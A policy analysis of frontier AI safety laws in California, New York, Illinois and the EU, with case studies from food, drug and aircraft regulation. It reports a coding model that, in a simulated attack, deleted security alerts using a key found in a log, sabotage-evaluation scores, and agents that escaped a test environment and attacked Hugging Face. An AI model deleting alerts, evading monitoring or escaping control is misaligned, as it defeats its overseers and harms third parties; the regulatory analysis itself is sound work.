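By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted process mandates for frontier AI, though only California's and the EU's were in force. Each requires developers to study the most serious risks, write down how they will handle them and follow what they wrote. None sets a minimum time for review, so a company slows down only if the required steps take time and the company fears the consequences of skipping them.

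| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Much as in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
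| What they assess and publish | Catastrophic risks; a framework, and a report with each new model | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Systemic risks; a framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they sign the Code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
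| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must they wait before release? | No | No | No | No fixed wait, but signatories may not proceed while they judge the risk unacceptable |

### What California leaves to the developer

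SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers, protects its model weights and reviews its risk assessments when deciding on a release.

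The law requires the company to describe its approach to each subject, but mostly doesn't specify what that approach should be. A framework that committed the company to outside testing only in rare cases would probably satisfy the law, as would one that gave a safety committee a single day to review the results.

A company may publish its report on a new model at the same time as it releases the model, so outsiders have no time to read the report and object before release. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. This appears to let a company relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule, and explain the change up to 30 days after making it.

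Whistleblower protections have a similar timing problem. A large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risk a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on what it has done. If an employee objects to a launch planned for next week, the update could come after the launch. The employee can also go straight to the attorney general, but that office has no power under SB 53 to halt the launch.

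Nobody routinely checks whether developers follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 also missed many models at first. Outside analysts estimated in late 2025 that only a few exceeded its computing threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although they had proved much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models in US government tests.

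### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

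New York's RAISE Act kept two advantages over California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to require more specific frameworks without new legislation. This could make the act stronger than its text suggests, but only if the office has people who can tell a good framework from a poor one.

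Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audits will test whether a company follows its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

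An auditor should catch a company that promised a test and didn't run it, but could also find a company fully compliant because it promised very little. An annual audit also comes too late to delay most launches, though a company that expects one has more reason to finish its tests before launch.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills, finds that the most demanding ones have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. If a law mostly requires leading developers to continue what they were already doing, a lack of visible change in its first years could mean either that it prevents backsliding or that it does nothing.

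### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice turns these general duties into detailed steps. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show compliance another way. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

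The Code comes closer than the state laws to making a company wait, because a signatory may not go ahead with a model whose risks fail the company's own criteria. The signatory must give the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The Code's 20 business days for testing are a benchmark for adequate work, so a company in a hurry can argue that its tests needed less time.

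The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that no American state gained from its frontier AI law. But the Commission doesn't approve models before release, so it would usually act after customers had access.

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them with fines until a year later, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties have been enforceable for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether the threat of a fine affects model releases.

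The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would start them by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, but it shows that a law that leaves the details to standards bodies can be held up when their work is late.

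### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explains the rating. The company had the model try 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, 16 times each, and counted an attack as a success if any attempt worked. The model succeeded in 12 of the 15, while its predecessor succeeded in just over half. In one exercise, the model's attack set off security alarms. It found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and continued the attack. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the model automating attacks at the High level, and added monitoring and access limits to prevent misuse.

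The Midas Project's complaint concerned a different set of safeguards, against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that its framework required them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, judged that this model lacked that ability.

OpenAI's own results can support either side. The company wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside testing group, scored the model's ability to sabotage AI research when told to at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and found that the model outperformed human specialists. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken any safety argument that relied on the model being unable to do harm.

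However, the model solved none of a harder set of multi-stage cyber challenges run by the security lab Irregular. It did no better than its predecessor on two tests of AI research and engineering, and Apollo found that it seldom deceived anyone covertly. The model's autonomy could have improved without reaching the level that triggers the safeguards, and OpenAI had no definitive test for that level.

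Critics therefore focused on the wording. According to Nolan, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release rather than in the accompanying report.

SB 53 treats these two complaints differently. A company that makes a misleading statement about its compliance has a defence if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it sincerely read the framework differently. But a court might give a company some latitude in interpreting an ambiguous framework that it wrote itself.

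No court appears to have decided the question, nor does there appear to have been a public penalty or settlement. Other developers still have to guess how courts will read vague promises and whether the state will enforce them.

### Do binding frameworks become vaguer?

The complaint gives companies a reason to promise less, and OpenAI's next legal document is the best available evidence of how a developer responds.

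In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its binding framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework can go beyond them.

Parts of the new framework are loose. OpenAI describes tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but promises "appropriate safety mitigations" instead of listing the safeguards each tier requires. It says it "may" seek advice from outside experts and uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, and says the same of the loss-of-control tiers except where they concern AI that improves itself. The new framework has no clear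 counterpart to the promise at issue in February.

In other respects, the legal framework requires more. It treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risk categories, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't. It also commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless the company adds enough safeguards. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, but this commitment is legally binding.

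OpenAI also has an ordinary reason for keeping two documents, since the legal definitions of a frontier model depend on computing power and the company may want to apply its own rules to smaller models. Anthropic likewise keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Still, having two documents makes it easier for a company to put firm promises in one that the law may not enforce. SB 53 would forbid misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appeared, but a company could honestly announce that it was dropping a voluntary promise.

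This evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI may have drafted the new framework before the February complaint, and the vague wording may partly reflect how immature the tests are. A better study would compare many developers' frameworks before and after they became binding and count the promises that became optional.

OpenAI faced further allegations even after the wording became vaguer. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published no risk tiers under the new framework for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The system cards for these models instead used the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control.

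OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the legal framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. That doesn't quite answer the complaint, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a company makes under its legal framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should probably have published them. If it didn't assign them, it would have to argue that assigning them wasn't appropriate or practicable, or that its other tests served the same purpose.

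The argument is easier to make for cyberattacks and weapons, which the system cards do cover, than for loss of control, especially after the company's models had broken out of a test environment.

### The breach that SB 53 did not reach

That breakout, which led to the attack on Hugging Face in July, showed that a break-in at another company can fall outside SB 53's list of incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack that injures nobody counts only if its harm amounts to a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't testing for such behaviour.

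In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap. The Next Web reports that the company wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers what happened to Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that took over someone's computers to use their processing power without reading any private data.

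OpenAI didn't ask for a waiting period, but monitoring could delay training if a company had to investigate each alarm before resuming. OpenAI had recently taken on that burden itself, so a rule that imposed it on competitors would have reduced its disadvantage. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it wasn't clear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued the breach under older laws. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that his office opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena on OpenAI. He sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance on its first page.

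The state's complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. It attributes these failures to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

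One allegation in the suit is that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Promising the public one thing and doing another may be an unfair or deceptive practice, so prosecutors can use a company's promises against it even without a process mandate. The suit also seeks an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework.

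If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to test carefully, but they may also have a reason to publish fewer details about their testing. SB 53 counters that second incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so the two kinds of law may work better together than either does alone.

### A fine worth minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small even for the smallest company with the full duties. At $500 million a year in revenue, such a company takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in under 18 minutes, and its revenue has probably grown since.

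To deter a violation, the fine has to exceed the extra profit from launching early, not the company's total revenue, most of which it keeps even if it delays a release. Suppose a developer of this size skips two weeks of required tests, and the earlier launch raises its revenue for those two weeks by 1%, or about $11.5 million. If a fifth of that is profit, the developer gains $2.3 million, more than twice the maximum fine for one violation. The fine is an even weaker deterrent if the attorney general may never discover the breach.

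The fine applies to each violation, but the statute doesn't say how to count violations. The maximum for the September allegations would be $3 million if each model counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing risk categories counts separately for each model. The law also ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for every omission.

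Once the other state laws apply, one launch could break all three. A repeat offender might then pay up to $7 million: $1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois. The expected penalty would exceed the $2.3 million profit in the example if the chance of paying in full were above about one in three. With New York's original $30 million penalty alone, a chance of about one in 13 would have been enough to match that profit.

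Europe's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of annual revenue. That is about 11 days of sales for any company, or $900 million for one with $30 billion in annual revenue. In the example, about a 1-in-400 chance of paying it would cancel the gain. The Commission would presumably reserve fines of that size for serious cases, but a company can't be sure its own case won't be one of them.

Companies also obey laws for reasons outside this calculation. A violation can frighten customers, help plaintiffs in other lawsuits and make employees refuse to cooperate. Managers may simply not want to break the law. If SB 53 slows a launch, these are probably the main reasons, because the fine alone is too small to cause a delay.

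### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

An earlier law, New York City's Local Law 144, combines a small fine with a duty that companies can interpret for themselves. Under the law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

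In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, with fewer than 5% of the employers having posted an audit.

The other 95% may not all have broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that its managers give other factors enough weight to exempt it, post nothing, and never explain why. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

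Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Lobbying had narrowed its definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. An employer whose audit revealed bias could keep using the tool, because the law required it only to publish the result.

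The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

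Frontier AI laws should be easier to enforce in some ways. They cover perhaps a dozen companies, whose launches are widely reported, and a company like OpenAI couldn't plausibly claim to be too small to be covered. A missing framework would be obvious within a day. The September complaint shows how quickly a watchdog can compare a new system card with a published framework.

SB 53 shares the more serious problem with Local Law 144, which is that the regulated company applies a vague test using information that outsiders lack. A New York employer decides whether its software has enough influence to need an audit, and OpenAI decided whether its model had enough autonomy to need additional safeguards. SB 53 also depends on complaints, as Local Law 144 did, and its fines are small for the companies that pay them.

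A law could narrow this discretion by requiring a company to publish its reasons for deciding that a safeguard or test doesn't apply. New York City's employers could make that decision without disclosing it, whereas OpenAI explained its interpretation in its safety report. If companies had to publish their reasons some days before a launch, regulators could object before it went ahead.

### Looking for an effect on release dates

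The most direct evidence that these laws give testers more time would be a launch that a company postponed because a required step was incomplete, with emails or minutes showing that the law was part of the reason. OpenAI's internal records, for example, might show whether its lawyers pressed for the pause after the Hugging Face attack. The number of frameworks published can't show whether testers got more time.

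Lawsuits may produce such records. The attorney general's suit concerns testing more than release decisions, but documents about the pressure to move quickly could cover both. These records would come from companies that have been sued, so they might not be typical of the industry.

Comparisons between states won't help much, because a developer normally releases the same model in California, New York and Illinois. It would be better to compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it. If only those above it began to give testers more time in 2026, the law would be a likely cause. But there may be only one or two companies near the threshold, and a company that crosses it is probably changing in other ways too.

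Researchers could also compare the same company's testing periods before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after EU fines became possible in August 2026, and after Illinois's audits begin in 2028. They would have to account for faster automated tests and for incidents such as the July attack. If testing time rose suddenly at several developers in the same month, with no recent accident, the rise would be hard to explain without the law.

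The official reports now planned won't contain enough information for this. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, but it will combine cases and remove company names, and it doesn't have to report how long anyone tested a model. Illinois's auditors will be in a better position, since checking whether a company followed its framework usually means finding out what it did and when. If they also recorded when each required test ended and when managers approved the launch, regulators could see how often the approval came first.

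## What process mandates achieved in other industries

AI laws that mandate process are too new to show much, but US factories and slaughterhouses have worked under similar rules for decades. Drug approval and aircraft certification also show what can happen to a safety review when reviewers are short of time. In each case, we can ask whether firms changed what they did, whether harm fell, and whether the rule kept careful firms from losing ground to faster rivals. Researchers have studied the last question least.

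### Factories that only had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The laws generally did not require factories to carry out their plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in those states with plants elsewhere in the country, just over 31,000 in all. Because the data covered several years, Bennear could compare how much the plants improved as well as how clean they were.

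Plants that state law required to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing a process or ingredient to produce less waste. The extra improvement lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change conduct even when nobody has to follow the plan. The fading also fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a firm voluntarily carries out a plan only if doing so pays. Under this model, a factory would make the cheap improvements in the first few years and leave the expensive ones undone.

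Harm may not have fallen as much as reported releases did. The figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants report their own releases by weight. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A plant also has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 25,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 26,000 to 24,000, its reported releases can drop to zero although little has changed. Bennear therefore also checked whether plants under the laws were reporting fewer chemicals.

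Better monitoring can also distort self-reported figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which examines similar plans, notes that better monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. States that chose to pass these laws may also have differed from other states in ways that made their factories cleaner.

A voluntary programme in the chemical industry had more mixed results. Under Responsible Care, the industry association requires its members to assess accident risks, write emergency plans and train their staff (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants of non-members. Their *Testing the Effects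 of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. An accident can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. This suggests that firms take a process more seriously when they bear the harm themselves.

The planning laws gave careful factories little protection from competitors. A factory in Massachusetts still competed with factories in states without such a law, and with local ones that wrote a plan and ignored it. The laws worked anyway because many of the improvements apparently cost little or saved money, which would not be true of six extra weeks of AI testing during a race.

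### Food safety plans backed by laboratory tests

After hamburgers contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7 killed four children in 1993, the US Department of Agriculture required every meat and poultry plant to adopt a HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) plan, which identifies where contamination can occur and how the plant will control it. The rule took effect for large plants in January 1998, for small ones a year later and for the smallest in 2000.

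The department also tested for *Salmonella*. Inspectors took a set of samples from each plant, 51 for chicken carcasses, and the plant failed if too many were positive. The limits reflected how common *Salmonella* had been nationally before the rule.

| Share of samples with *Salmonella* | Before HACCP | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken carcasses | 20% | 11.5% | 16.3% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

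Contamination fell in both products at first, but much of the reduction in chicken had been lost by 2005. The department responded in 2006 by testing plants with poor results more often, and in 2008 it began to publish their names. The share of positive chicken samples had fallen back to 8.5% by 2007, so part of the improvement came before any plant was named.

These numbers have no proper comparison group, because the rule eventually applied to every plant. The department also warned that its later tests, unlike the surveys before the rule, did not give a nationally representative estimate. Plants had other reasons to improve. The 1993 outbreak led to expensive lawsuits, and restaurant chains began testing the beef they bought.

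A second rule change gives more specific evidence. Many beef plants had decided in their HACCP plans that *E. coli* O157:H7 was not reasonably likely to occur, so they had no controls aimed at it. In October 2002, the department told beef plants to reconsider because of new evidence that the germ was more common than previously thought. Most then made major changes to their plans. The share of ground beef samples that tested positive had been nearly flat for two years, then fell from 0.78% in 2002 to 0.17% in 2004.

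The timing suggests that the order worked. It also shows how a required process can fail for years if the firm decides which dangers deserve attention. OpenAI made a similar judgment when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy that would have triggered extra safeguards. In the beef industry, though, the regulator had its own laboratory results and could tell the plants they were wrong.

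Changes in human illness are harder to attribute to the rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2011 that infections with *E. coli* O157 in the areas it monitors were 44% lower in 2010 than in 1996–98, but *Salmonella* infections had not fallen significantly. People also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and pets, so meat plants could have improved without much effect on the total number of *Salmonella* infections.

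Fruit juice allows a narrower comparison because investigators can often trace an outbreak to it. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. The rule also combines a plan with a required result, since most producers must reduce the most dangerous germ in their juice by a factor of 100,000.

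The meat rule should protect careful plants from careless competitors better than the state planning laws do. Meat can't be sold across state lines without federal inspection, and foreign plants have to work under an equivalent system. If the department withdraws its inspectors, a plant has to stop operating.

But a court weakened that threat in 2001. The department had tried to withdraw its inspectors from Supreme Beef, a Texas company that failed three rounds of *Salmonella* tests. A federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't shut the plant on those results alone, because the *Salmonella* might have arrived in the meat the company bought. By contrast, the department had treated ground beef contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7 as illegal to sell since 1994. The most lasting improvement was in beef, where a bad test result could keep the product off the market.

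### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Under US drug law, companies test a new drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell it. Until 1992, the agency faced no binding time limit. Congress then let it charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency was expected to finish 90% of reviews within six months for priority drugs and 12 months (later ten) for others. If it missed the targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

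Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used these deadlines to study how time pressure affects a review. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

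They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval, grouping them by whether they were approved in the last two months before a deadline or at any other time. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, whether the drug had priority, and how many treatments already existed.

Drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to later receive a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, with odds 3.27 times as high. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. These odds ratios are close to ratios of risk because both events are uncommon. For example, if 5% of other drugs got a new black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline did.

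Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage from deadlines occurs at the end of a review, when staff settle the label's wording and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. These late steps resemble the ones an AI developer is most likely to shorten before a launch.

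### The dispute over the drug data

FDA economists challenged the finding from the start. Carpenter had published an earlier version in March 2008, and four months later KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that he had corrected errors the agency found. He said the agency's own records had errors too. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a handful of coding mistakes can change them substantially.

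Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the larger study, that it still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant. All three also worked on *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of a review and later warnings or withdrawals. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

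Difficult drugs may take longer to review and therefore reach the deadline more often, and they might cause more problems however long the agency spent on them. Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs on their known characteristics, but that can't rule out this possibility.

Researchers outside the original dispute have found some support for Carpenter. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted 123 safety events, which included FDA safety announcements as well as warnings and withdrawals. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events, but products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. A quick review may be good enough if the product is simple, and the danger seems to come from having to finish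 a difficult review by a fixed date.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoided some of these problems by looking at dates with no legal importance. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Those drugs had about 20% more reports of adverse effects in both the US and European data. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in East Asia.

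It's hard to explain the holiday pattern by the difficulty of the drugs. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. American drugs due for a December decision, based on when their applications arrived, were no more dangerous, so companies were probably not timing weak applications to exploit the rush. However, the US result is only marginally significant with the fullest controls, and reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure.

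Deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA decisions and probably made some of them worse, though the size of the effect is uncertain. But faster approval also gets useful drugs to people sooner, so patients may not have been worse off overall. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, but they couldn't measure how many lives earlier access saved.

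The law protects careful drug companies from rivals that would skip the review, since nobody can sell a new drug without approval. But the time pressure moved to the regulator. The same could happen to an AI agency that had to clear every model within 30 days. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when regulators approve drugs in a busy period, they re-examine them before they go on sale. An AI agency could similarly extend its deadline when several developers submit models at once.

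### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the following August, after American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, had placed a large order with Airbus. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

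In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled. The company first designed the software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

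Certification goes further than a process mandate, because a manufacturer must show that its design meets safety standards. But the FAA let Boeing do much of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's certification unit, and some of them were authorised to approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. The FAA eventually delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

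Some of what went wrong would have been a problem no matter who did the checking. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) found that Boeing had tested how pilots would react if MCAS activated by mistake, but not with the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the real emergencies, the crews faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported the same year that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, so nobody at the agency had a full picture of what the software had become. Better test rules and a duty to submit a complete new assessment after each major design change might have prevented these failures of process.

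Other failures came from a lack of independence. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would take four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. They apparently broke no rule by staying silent. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure.

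Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. At a 2013 meeting, according to the minutes, Boeing staff warned that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed with the plan to present MCAS as part of an older system. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

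The certification procedure generated a great deal of work, much of it presumably sound, but it failed where an honest answer would have cost Boeing sales. Boeing also remained under pressure from Airbus, even though both companies had to pass certification. Each still gained by passing sooner, and Boeing gained by passing with fewer conditions. A common rule stops companies from gaining an advantage by skipping review, but they can still gain one by getting through it faster than their rivals.

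Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, though they still work for the manufacturer. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and a supervisor who interferes with those employees can face a civil penalty. For AI, this case supports Anthropic's and ARI's proposals to keep developers from choosing or controlling their evaluators. It also suggests that evaluators should be required, as well as permitted, to report bad results to the government.

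### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

The cases differ in too many ways to show which feature of a rule matters most. But the rules worked better where someone outside the company could measure the result, check the work and keep a bad product off the market.

| Rule | Can outsiders measure results? | Who checks the work? | Strongest sanction | Could the regulator judge the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
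| State toxics planning | Partly, from plants' own reports | Mostly the plants | Penalties for failing to plan | Varied by state |
| Meat and poultry HACCP | Yes, by laboratory test | Federal inspectors | Closing the plant | Poorly at first, then better |
| Drug approval | Mostly years later | The FDA | Refusing approval | Yes, if it had time |
| 737 MAX certification | Mostly after accidents | Largely Boeing employees | Grounding the plane | Not for MCAS |
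| State frontier AI laws | For some behaviour | Mostly the developers; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines of $1 million to $3 million | Unproven |
| EU rules for frontier AI | For some behaviour | Developers and the AI Office | Withdrawal, or 3% of revenue | Unproven |

Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition. Gray Swan can count how often an agent cheats, much as a laboratory counts contaminated chicken, and a regulator could use that count to question a developer's plan. But nobody can count averted epidemics, so for the most serious risks, AI regulators are closer to the FAA before the crashes, relying on tests that may omit whatever would make a real emergency difficult.

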